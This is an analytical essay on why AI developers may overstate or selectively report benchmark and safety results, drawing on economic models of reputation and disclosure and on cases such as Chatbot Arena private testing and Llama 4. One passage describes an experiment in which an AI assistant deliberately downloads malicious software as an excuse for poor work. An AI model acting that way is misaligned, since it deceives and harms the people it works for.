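| 0.8 | none |

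When the audience already expects the model to be safe, a developer that wants to look competent and to sell the model has two reasons to say "safe", so it won't report truthfully however small its stake in adoption. When the audience expects danger, a developer with no stake would say "unsafe" whatever it found, in order to look competent. A moderate stake gives it a reason to report good news when it has some. Sceptical audiences may therefore get more truthful reports than trusting ones, provided that good news can still change their decision. If adoption is worth far more to the developer than a reputation for careful testing, as it may be for a major release, the developer says "safe" at every prior in the table.

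Pavesi and Scotti (2014), in *Experts, conflicts of interest, and reputation for ability*, analyze the same combination of motives. In an earlier version, they report that wanting to look able can make an expert truthful even when everyone knows about the conflict of interest. But past a certain point, a better reputation makes truth-telling harder, because the audience gives more weight to what a respected expert says, so a lie has more effect. By this logic, the developers with the best reputations for testing may also have the most to gain from misusing that reputation.

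A developer also differs from these experts because it built the model it reports on. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the truth about the world is unrelated to the expert's ability, so an expert can truthfully report bad news without looking less able. But an "unsafe" result suggests that the developer is poor at making safe models, even if it is good at testing them. Its wish to look competent at building models therefore adds to the pressure to report "safe".

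These distortions affect claims that a developer cannot prove. Morris points out that if an adviser could later prove what she had seen, concern for her reputation could keep her truthful. A developer is close to that position when it reports a benchmark score that others can reproduce, but not when it judges catastrophic risk to be "low".

Developers can also protect their image by keeping quiet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that developers disclose whether and how they have stress-tested the safeguards on models they use internally. It warns that they may be reluctant to disclose this when the results point to weak safeguards or poor safety practices.

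## What if every published number is true but some are left out?

A developer can mislead people without lying, by not disclosing weak safeguards or by publishing only its best scores. In theory, this should not work if the developer could have proved what it left out.

### Why silence should give a developer away

In a simple example, a model's quality is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80. Its developer knows the figure, can either prove it or say nothing, and wants the audience's estimate to be as high as possible. If every developer said nothing, the audience would estimate the average, 50, so developers with 60 or 80 do better by publishing. Once they publish, silence can only mean 20 or 40. The audience's estimate for a silent developer then falls to 30, so the developer with 40 publishes too. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and the audience can tell from its silence that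 the figure is 20.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who can withhold data about a product or be vague about them, but cannot misreport them. Vagueness doesn't help him, because the buyer reads every vague claim in the least favourable way. If the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer assumes that it only just meets it. Milgrom proves that, in equilibrium, the salesman reveals everything that bears on the purchase, a result economists call unravelling. He credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

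By this reasoning, a system card without the usual test of weapons knowledge should alarm readers as much as a bad result would. But the proof assumes, as Milgrom points out, that the buyer can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests studying a buyer who cannot check how many results the salesman has, but does not pursue the idea.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

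Ronald Dye's 1985 model of corporate disclosure covers a case like this, in which investors don't know whether a manager has anything to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains the mechanism with the example of a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. He announces high quality when he finds it and says nothing when he finds low quality, because buyers may think he is silent because the test was inconclusive.

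In the example with four quality levels, suppose half of all developers have no result, and their models average 50. If developers with results of 20 or 40 also stay silent, they make up another quarter of all developers and average 30. The audience's estimate of a silent developer's model is then (0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 30) ÷ 0.75, or about 43. That is more than 40, so these developers do better by staying silent, while developers with results of 60 or 80 publish. The table repeats the calculation for other proportions.

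| Share of developers with a result | Who hides a result | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Only the developer with 20, to no effect | 20 |
| 90% | The developer with 20 | 29 |
| 50% | Developers with 20 or 40 | 43 |
| 10% | Developers with 20 or 40 | 49 |

The developer with a result of 40 starts to hide it once fewer than two-thirds of developers have a result. The audience's estimates are still right on average but wrong in individual cases. When half of developers have a result, the audience overrates the worst model by 23 points. It also underrates developers that have no result, because it suspects them of hiding a bad one.

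Real audiences are less suspicious than this. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average these expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

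If readers assume that an unpublished score is average, developers whose models score 20 or 40 will hide their results, even when every developer has a result to publish. Readers will then estimate that these models score 50, when they average 30. Feedback could correct this mistake, but readers of system cards seldom get any, because a developer that omits a result rarely publishes it later.

### Why a good record does not rule out omissions

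If a developer publishes only true figures but leaves some out, later checks will confirm its claims as often as those of a developer that publishes everything. The selective developer can therefore earn a good reputation for accuracy while continuing to omit figures.

An omission is exposed only if someone outside learns that the developer ran the test and the audience then concludes that the developer hid the result on purpose. In the basic example of repeated reporting, a lie with a 50% chance of exposure had to gain the developer more than 45 to be worthwhile. If outsiders have a 20% chance of learning about an unpublished test, and then a 30% chance of judging the omission dishonest, the chance of exposure, p, is 0.06, and the omission is worthwhile if it gains the developer more than 5.4.

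The second step is hard because developers often have good reasons to discard a result. OpenAI's misconfigured runs of HealthBench, for example, needed replacing. But staff may look harder for mistakes after a disappointing run than after a pleasing one. The published figures would then be too favourable even if nobody meant to deceive.

### The best of ten runs

A developer can inflate a score without inventing anything by running a benchmark several times and publishing only the best result. Suppose a model's true score, its average over very many runs, is 70, and single runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, or 70 + 1.54 × 2 = 73.1.

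| Number of runs | Average best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 71.1 |
| 5 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 73.1 |
| 20 | 73.7 |
| 50 | 74.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few runs, so this trick doesn't take many. Three points can be enough to change a ranking. If a rival's model has a true score of 72 and the rival publishes a single run, the weaker model's best score from ten runs will beat that run's score about two times in three.

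Outsiders would struggle to expose this. One rerun would probably give a score nearer 70, but the developer could attribute the difference to chance. Ten reruns would average around 70, with a standard error of about 0.6, which would show that 73.1 was unusually high. They still would not prove that the developer had picked it, because about 6% of single runs score at least 73.1 by chance.

The selection would do little harm if readers knew about it. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can consider only some of the salesman's results. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer, who knows how many results exist, assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, readers who knew that a developer had published the best of ten runs could subtract three points from the score.

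If readers don't know the number of runs, think one and ten are equally likely, and have no other evidence about the model, they should subtract about 1.5 points from the published score. A developer that ran the test once and got 70 then receives credit for 68.5, while one that picked a 73 from ten runs receives credit for 71.5, although their models are equally good. This gives the first developer an incentive to rerun its tests too.

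### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model there and could then release only the best one, while the scores of the others stayed private. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none.

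Outsiders learned about these versions only because the researchers collected thousands of contests from the site and worked out which developers had made the anonymous models. The researchers still could not see the private scores, so outsiders don't know how much Meta gained.

In the researchers' simulations, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as people keep voting.

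Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is probably right, but a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from this noise. LMArena's better answer is that votes cast after release gradually correct a lucky early score, though a benchmark score that a developer publishes only once isn't corrected this way.

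Real differences between versions remain when new votes are collected. The researchers entered two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release by the team's own measures, and the versions scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena considers it good that testing helps developers find their best models. But the version the site's voters like most may not be the best for customers doing other work.

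LMArena says that any developer may test unreleased models, and that it publishes scores only for publicly available models so that developers cannot simply report their highest test score. The blogger Simon Willison objects that a developer can still see the scores before deciding which model to release. He adds that the missing scores would help people judge how good each company is at building useful models. Both sides have a stake in this dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

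### What announcements leave out

Choosing among benchmarks has much the same effect as choosing among runs. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will score higher than the other on about ten by chance. Each developer could then truthfully publish a list of benchmarks on which its model beats the other.

Developers had plenty of freedom to leave results out of the launch announcements that Baack and colleagues catalogued. Of the 231 benchmarks in their 2025 data, 89 appeared in the announcement of just one model. The most frequently highlighted benchmark, a set of problems from a mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and the fifteenth most frequently highlighted appeared in 16%. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to advertise their own models. During the year, they shifted from highlighting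 tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning towards highlighting tests of models carrying out tasks on their own.

These figures do not show that anyone hid a bad result. The study could not cover tests that developers ran but did not announce, and older benchmarks become less useful once most models do well on them. More than a quarter of the benchmarks had come out in 2025. But this turnover gives developers an innocent explanation for nearly any missing result. If developers reported the same 20 tests at every launch, readers would notice a missing one at once and could take it as a sign of a bad result.

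Baack and colleagues found no safety benchmarks in the announcements. They excluded model cards, including system cards, so this finding covers what developers advertise, not everything they disclose.

### Half of a safety result

A safety report can also mislead by giving only one of two figures that readers need together. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test each model both without its safeguards and with them. The first test estimates what the model could help someone do if they got past the safeguards, for example by rewording requests, training the model further or stealing it. The second estimates how well the safeguards work. The table summarises the paper's conclusions for each combination of results.

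| Dangerous abilities without safeguards? | Refuses dangerous requests with safeguards? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Probably safe to release, even for anyone to download |
| No | No | May be safe to release, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Yes | Yes | May be safe to offer online with restrictions, but not to download |
| Yes | No | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

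If a developer reports only that its model refuses dangerous requests, readers can't tell the first row from the third. This difference matters a great deal if customers can remove the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues note that Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place, while letting customers further train versions of the model on unrestricted data.

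Their March 2025 review found different gaps at different companies. OpenAI had reported both kinds of result for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 and 3.5 for weapons-related abilities using versions that seldom refused, but had not reported how the versions with safeguards performed. Meta had summarised in one sentence its tests of whether Llama 3.1 could help with such weapons, without making clear whether safeguards were on. These models are now old, so the review is better evidence of how much reporting varied between companies than of what they report today.

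Some developers publish no safety results. According to Bowen and colleagues, the model card for DeepSeek-V3 contained no safety evaluation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can download and run. In January 2026, 498 of them had a model card, but only 376 of the cards had material specifically about safety. These cards often contained a general warning that the model might produce harmful content but described no test.

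If users punished such gaps, one might expect better-documented models to be more popular. Chae and colleagues found practically no relation between a model's downloads and how much its model card covered safety and related topics. This gives no sign that developers lose many users by disclosing little, but it is only weak evidence that users don't care, because all 500 models were popular and the researchers measured coverage by counting keywords.

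### Reasons to withhold

Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold results. Details of a test of whether a model can help with weapons might show an attacker which requests it can help with, and a list of successful attacks on its safeguards would be more dangerous. Publishing a private benchmark's questions would let other developers train on them. A score for an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans to its rivals. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing on a leaderboard can be legitimate, but they want to limit the number of versions tested and have every score published permanently.

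Such costs can also protect developers with bad results. In the example with four quality levels, suppose again that every developer has a result, but that publishing it costs the equivalent of 15 points. If developers with 20 and 40 stay silent, the audience's estimate after silence is 30. A developer with 60 gets 60 − 15 = 45 by publishing, so it publishes. One with 40 would get only 25, so it stays silent. The audience therefore cannot treat silence as proof of the worst result, and the developer with 20 gets an estimate of 30.

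Bowen and colleagues accept that security may justify withholding some details. At a minimum, they want developers to state publicly whether a model crossed a set threshold, as Anthropic had done. Such a statement reveals little to attackers, but it also lets the developer be vague, and Milgrom's sceptical buyer would assume that a model described as below the threshold was only just below it. They also propose that developers give the full results and methods to approved government bodies in confidence, which would protect sensitive details from rivals and attackers. Customers would still rely on the public summary.

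## Who would punish a developer for a misleading report?

Developers have several audiences, but the basic condition for honest reporting assumes only one, which stops trusting a developer once it discovers a lie. An audience can deter a false report only if it is likely to learn the truth, controls something the developer wants, and cares enough about the lie to withhold that thing.

### What each audience can see and withhold

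| Audience | What it can observe | What it can withhold | What it mostly cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | How the model performs in their own work | Sales | Performance, and harm to themselves |
| Investors | Revenue, announcements, company filings | Capital | Profit |
| Employees | Unpublished results, and who chose what to publish | Their work and their silence | Pay, professional pride, sometimes safety |
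| Rivals | The version on sale | Little, but they can publicise a lie | Market share |
| Journalists | Leaks and public failures | Favourable coverage | Stories that interest readers |
| Governments | Whatever the law or an agreement lets them see | Permission and contracts | Safety, security, national advantage |

Customers can easily punish exaggerated claims about performance, because they soon notice when a model can't do their work. They have less reason to punish a false claim about catastrophic risk, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the model. A customer who gives up a useful model over such a claim bears the whole loss and gets almost none of the benefit.

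Investors' interests depend on when they plan to sell. Inflated scores hurt someone who will hold a developer's shares for ten years but may benefit someone who will sell next month. Investors also learn little about safety from what companies publish. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined companies' annual reports to the US securities regulator. The top technology firms often seemed to blame risks to society on misuse by others, and described risks from their own systems in general or hypothetical terms. *Unmitigated?* (2026) looked at the world's largest companies, not only AI developers, and found that most acknowledge no AI risks in public. Outsiders therefore can't tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that ignores them, and a company that does disclose gains little credit and may attract criticism.

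Employees know the most about how a developer got its results. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit" for Llama 4, and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the remark as an example of developers gaming benchmarks. But employees who speak out may lose their jobs or break a contract. OpenAI's exit contracts barred departing staff from disparaging the company until the news site Vox exposed the clauses and OpenAI removed them.

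Governments have the clearest interest in safety claims. Besides any legal penalties, they can delay a release, as the US government did with GPT-5.6. But they often depend on the developer for information, and they may want a domestic company to stay ahead of foreign ones. Overall, the people who know whether a safety claim is true often have reasons to keep quiet, and those who could withhold the most money care mainly about performance.

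### Speaking to investors and regulators at once

A developer usually wants investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is safe. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies when a speaker with two audiences can be believed. The speaker knows which of two possible facts is true. Each audience chooses between two actions and wants its action to fit the truth, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each audience.

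Suppose a model is either powerful and therefore dangerous, or modest and harmless. Investors fund the developer if they think the model is powerful, and regulators restrict the model if they think it is powerful. If the model is powerful, funding is worth 6 to the developer and freedom from restrictions is worth 4. If it is modest, funding is worth 2 and freedom from restrictions is worth 3.

In private, the developer would tell investors that its model is powerful and regulators that it is modest, whatever the truth, so neither would believe it. In public, it has to give both the same message. If the model is powerful, the developer earns 6 by saying so and 4 by denying it. If the model is modest, the developer earns 3 by admitting it and 2 by claiming that the model is powerful. The developer therefore tells the truth in public, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

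The next table shows this case and three others. Each pair of numbers gives how much the developer gains by telling the truth instead of lying, first when the model is powerful and then when it is modest. An audience can believe the developer only if neither number is negative. For a public statement, each number is the sum of the developer's gains from the two audiences.

| Case | Investors | Regulators | Both, in public | Where honesty is possible |
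|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | 6, −2 | −4, 3 | 2, 1 | Only in public |
| No communication | 6, −5 | −4, 3 | 2, −2 | Nowhere |
| Subversion | 6, −5 | 1, 3 | 7, −2 | Only in private with regulators |
| One-sided discipline | 6, −2 | 1, 3 | 7, 1 | In public, or in private with regulators |

In the "no communication" case, funding is worth 5 even to a developer with a modest model, perhaps because it is short of cash. The developer then announces a powerful model whether or not it has one, so the public statement is uninformative. In the last two cases, a developer with a powerful model gains by telling regulators the truth, for example because the government will help protect the model from theft. Regulators could then believe a confidential report. In the subversion case, they could not believe the same report if investors could read it too. This supports Bowen and colleagues'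 proposal that developers give approved government bodies their full results in confidence.

Opposite temptations aren't enough to keep a developer honest. If funding were always worth 6 and freedom always worth 4, the developer would call every model powerful. Mutual discipline requires funding to matter more than freedom when the model is powerful, and less when it is modest. This may be true, because a developer with a powerful model can put more money to use meeting demand. But that developer also has more sales to lose if regulators restrict the model.

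Even when honest public reporting is possible, the developer may prefer to be vague. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who won't reveal which of two employees will get a promotion, because the other would leave. The developer is in a similar position if, without further information, investors would fund it and regulators would leave it alone. In the mutual discipline case, saying nothing then earns the developer 10 with a powerful model and 5 with a modest one, compared with 6 and 3 for telling the truth.

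A developer can also try to please both audiences by saying that its model is powerful but its safeguards make it safe, an option the two-fact model leaves out. The conflict between audiences is strongest for reports of what a model can do without safeguards. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, it advertised the model's power but also invited restrictions, which makes the announcement more believable than a simple boast.

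With only two possible facts, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both together. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) found that this can fail with three possible facts. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes how the speaker and the first audience communicate.

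### What journalists can do

Press coverage can make a company change a product. In May 2024, a Google search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The story spread from social media to the press, and Google improved the feature. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, cite this case and ask when media coverage alone could make developers build safe products.

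In their model, developers make either safe or unsafe products, and safe ones cost more to make. A developer earns the same from each user who adopts its product, safe or not, but users gain from safe products and lose from unsafe ones. Users can always adopt, never adopt, or follow one of two kinds of media. Good media charge a fee and judge developers correctly with probability q, while bad media are free and guess at random. Over time, developers and users copy strategies that are doing well.

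Only users who follow good media treat safe and unsafe developers differently, so the payoffs imply that safety is worthwhile for a developer if

(share of users following good media) × (2q − 1) × (earnings from adoption) > (extra cost of safety)

If a developer gains 0.4 from adoption and loses 0.1 by being safe, and good media are right 90% of the time, at least 31% of users must follow those media for safety to leave the developer better off. That share rises to 63% if good media are right only 70% of the time. If the developer loses more than 0.32 by being safe, safety leaves it worse off even when every user follows media that are right 90% of the time.

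Users will pay for good media only when doing so benefits them. With a fee of 0.05, a gain of 0.4 from a safe product and a loss of 0.8 from an unsafe one, users do best to follow good media when roughly 30% to 88% of developers are safe. Above that range, they do better to save the fee and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then multiply until good media are worth paying for again, and the cycle repeats. Below that range, users do best to adopt nothing, so developers have no reason to spend money on safety. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes of strategies, and 38.6% ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting. In separate simulations that included random changes of strategy, populations could escape this state.

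Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, give journalists and other commentators interests of their own, and add regulators. A commentator gains reputation from a correct recommendation and loses it from a wrong one. Investigating a developer is costly but always reveals the truth. Safe development without effective regulation is stable if the extra cost of safety is less than the earnings from adoption, and

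(cost of investigating) < (chance that a guess is wrong) × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

If commentators' guesses are wrong half the time and the penalty for a wrong guess is 1, any reward justifies an investigation that costs 0.5, but an investigation that costs 5 requires a reward of more than 9. Regulation is still necessary when commentators investigate regulators instead of developers.

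These results come from mathematical analysis and simulations with assumed payoffs, and neither team measured how real journalists affect real developers. Developers in these studies choose whether to make safe products, which is not quite the same as choosing whether to report honestly. The most doubtful assumption here is that commentators are penalized for their mistakes. If nobody learns whether a model posed a catastrophic risk, a commentator gains almost nothing by being right and loses almost nothing by being wrong. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues note that their model covers only harm to a product's own users, and that real media may be biased as well as careless.

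### Rivals expose lies and make them more tempting

Rival developers have the skill to detect a false benchmark score and may win customers by publicising it. But rivals share the benefits of exposing a lie. If checking a score costs 3 and would move business worth 10 away from the liar, a sole rival would check it. Five equal rivals would gain only 2 each, less than the cost of checking, so each would prefer to let another pay. Readers may also discount an accusation from a competitor.

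Competition also makes a high score more valuable to a developer. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites research finding that a model's leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) mentions reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI.

*Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English and French language models, describes the resulting race as a game. Each developer chooses how much benchmark data to include in its training, which raises its score but can make the model worse at other things. It benefits only from including more than its rivals do. Suppose including all the data when rivals include none gives a developer an advantage worth 5 and does 2 worth of harm to its model. If we ignore the risk of detection, each developer is better off by 3 if it includes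 all the data, whatever the others do. If they all do it, nobody gains an advantage and each loses 2.

Developers may also try to influence which tests become standard. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the incentive to do so grows as more depends on the scores and as it becomes easier for private companies to shape the tests.

The condition for honest reporting, g ≤ δpv/(1 − δ), combines these effects. Suppose δ is 0.9, the chance of discovery p is 0.1, and trust is worth v = 10 per period. The developer reports honestly if g, its gain from a lie, is at most 9. A new rival might triple p to 0.3 and, by cutting prices, halve v to 5, which raises the bound to 13.5. If the rival also raises g from 8 to 15, the developer will start lying, even though it is three times as likely to be caught.

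### When one developer's lie harms the others

Exposing a rival's false safety claim could reduce trust in all developers, which gives developers another reason to keep quiet about it. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) explains this kind of shared reputation by assuming that people see only part of each member's record and infer the rest from the group's behaviour. If they could see every record perfectly, the group's reputation would not matter.

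Suppose 40% of developers are always honest, 20% always lie and 40% are strategic. The audience has an even chance of finding out that a developer has lied before, and 5% of developers are replaced by new ones each period. A developer with no known lies is then truthful with probability 0.88 if strategic developers are honest, but only 0.56 if they lie. An audience that requires a probability of at least two-thirds will therefore trust a clean record only if strategic developers are honest. Either situation can persist, because strategic developers have a reason to keep a clean record only if the audience trusts it.

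One bad period can move the group permanently from trust to distrust. Suppose an unusually large temptation leads every strategic developer to lie once. In Tirole's model, those who have lied go on lying, since they have already damaged their records. Even if all newcomers were honest, the audience would distrust clean records for the next five periods. If the discount factor is 0.8 and a lie gains 30% of what trust is worth per period, newcomers won't wait that long to be trusted, so they lie too and trust never returns. A one-period crackdown on lying may have no lasting effect.

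AI developers are few and well known, so this model fits them less well than a large group of anonymous sellers. It applies best to claims about catastrophic risk, where one company's record provides little evidence.

Evidence from other markets suggests that the harm to innocent companies can be large. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that other German carmakers' annual US sales fell by 34.6% after regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests in 2015. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) examines the 2008 contamination scandal in the Chinese dairy industry. The guilty firms' export revenue fell by 84% relative to the industry's trend, and the paper estimates that the effect on uncontaminated firms was 64% as large. Innocent firms suffered less where buyers knew more about who was involved, and new firms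 suffered more than established ones.

People may generalise in the same way about AI. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments, with about 1,400 participants in total, involving an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. When the assistant was a named AI, participants thought worse of AIs in general, but a named human's misconduct did not lower their opinion of humans in general. The experiments measured attitudes to AI systems, so they are only indirect evidence about trust in the companies that make them.

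If a lie does the industry 100 units of harm through lost trust and five developers share the loss equally, the liar bears only 20. It will lie whenever it gains more than 20, even though the other four lose 80 in total. *Collective Reputation and Quality* (Winfree and McCluskey 2003) compares a shared reputation to a natural resource that anyone can exploit, so each firm uses it up too fast. In *The benefit of collective reputation*, two firms that consumers can't tell apart each have a long-run incentive to rely on the other's efforts, but sharing a good reputation also reduces the short-run temptation to exploit it. Which effect is stronger depends on consumers' prior beliefs and the information they receive.

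Developers could jointly try to protect their shared reputation. Winfree and McCluskey (2005) show that minimum quality standards can make all firms in a group better off, and that firms can also maintain quality by threatening to lower their own if others do. For AI developers, a minimum standard might specify which tests everyone must run and publish. Developers would still need a way to check whether each company reported its results truthfully.

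## How accurate have AI developers' published results been?

The record is fullest for public benchmarks, because outsiders can rerun them.

### Scores that anyone can rerun

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The eight models came out between 2023 and 2025.

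| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
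| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by its standard error and counted the result as significant if it was above 1.96 or below -1.96. The largest result was 1.0. Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

This is good evidence against large exaggerations but weak evidence against small ones. A published score would have failed the test only if it exceeded Epoch's by about 4 points for Grok 4, or by more than 6 for Claude Opus 4.1. In the earlier example, publishing the best of ten runs added only about 3 points. With a standard error of 2.7, the test would catch a 3-point exaggeration about one time in five. Even if all eight developers had exaggerated by that much, there would be a 17% chance that none failed.

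The test is also more lenient than it needs to be. For a model that gets 73% of questions right, chance in the selection of the 198 questions gives a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is what Epoch reports for Claude Opus 4.1. But Epoch and the developer used the same questions, so this error mostly cancels out when their scores are compared. If developers published their models' answers, comparing them with Epoch's question by question would make it possible to detect smaller gaps.

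Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's. If each were equally likely to be higher or lower, there would be a 14% chance that at least six were higher. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Without that score, six of seven are higher, the chance of at least six being higher falls to 6%, and the average difference is 1.1 points. This suggests that developers' published scores may tend to be slightly higher than Epoch's, but doesn't establish it.

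GPQA is also unusually easy to reproduce. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that different prompts and settings moved the score of one of OpenAI's open models between 74% and 80%, about as much as repeated runs under identical settings. Tests in which a model works through a task with tools are less stable, because results also depend on the scaffold, or harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and manages its memory. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Outside evaluators also make mistakes. Some companies that host open models returned errors or cut answers short, and an evaluator who counted these as wrong answers would underrate the model.

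A newer and broader comparison found a larger gap. Sam Donahue, a fellow of the research programme SPAR, compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores on 15 benchmarks for SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026). The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval: 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

The size of this gap is less certain than the interval suggests. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that Donahue used a language model to match the names of models and benchmarks, and sometimes to judge whether two evaluators had used comparable methods. His own audit lists 27 problems, including a bias in which versions of a model he matched. The same page describes a gap of 0.2 points on GPQA as typical of the average, which doesn't fit an average of 5.0. Developers' published scores still seem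 likely to lean upward. This can happen without any false statement, because a developer knows which settings suit its model and an independent evaluator usually gives every model the same settings.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reproduced the GPQA score that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published for its V4 Pro model, but found that DeepSeek's results overall made the model look too capable. V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but only about as well as the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's own set. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China over AI, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

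CAISI found much the same with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI reproduced two of the published scores, but its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) disputes Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai may have chosen benchmarks that favored its model, or the model may have been trained on problems similar to the public ones, and rerunning the published tests would not reveal either.

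Most scores have no second measurement to compare them with. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had been reported by only one party, either the developer or an outsider. In 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same measurement, 51.9% differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The researchers did not adjust for chance variation, so some of these differences are noise. For 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, developers disclosed none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and outsiders disclosed only 16.6% of them.

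One developer's inflated score can also end up in a rival's report. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. In 22 of the reports, the developer had copied some or all of the competing models' scores from other reports, and only eight reports included any third-party evaluation.

### Llama 4

When an outsider gets a lower score than the developer published, the developer may have lied, made a careless mistake or chosen favourable settings. There may also be no single right setting. The best explanation differs across four well-known disputes.

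Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and critics soon accused it of publishing scores from an internal version instead of the one people could use. Meta denied this. According to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle said outsiders couldn't reproduce the results because of differences between cloud services. That explanation was reasonable, given what Epoch later found about hosting companies.

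Yann LeCun contradicted this denial when he told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged". If he is right that the team used different models for different benchmarks, this is the closest of the four cases to lying. Every number may have been a real score for some version of Llama 4, but readers would have assumed they all described one model. LeCun was well placed to know, but he disagreed with Meta's strategy and was leaving to start his own company. The published accounts of his interview don't identify the benchmarks or the size of the effect.

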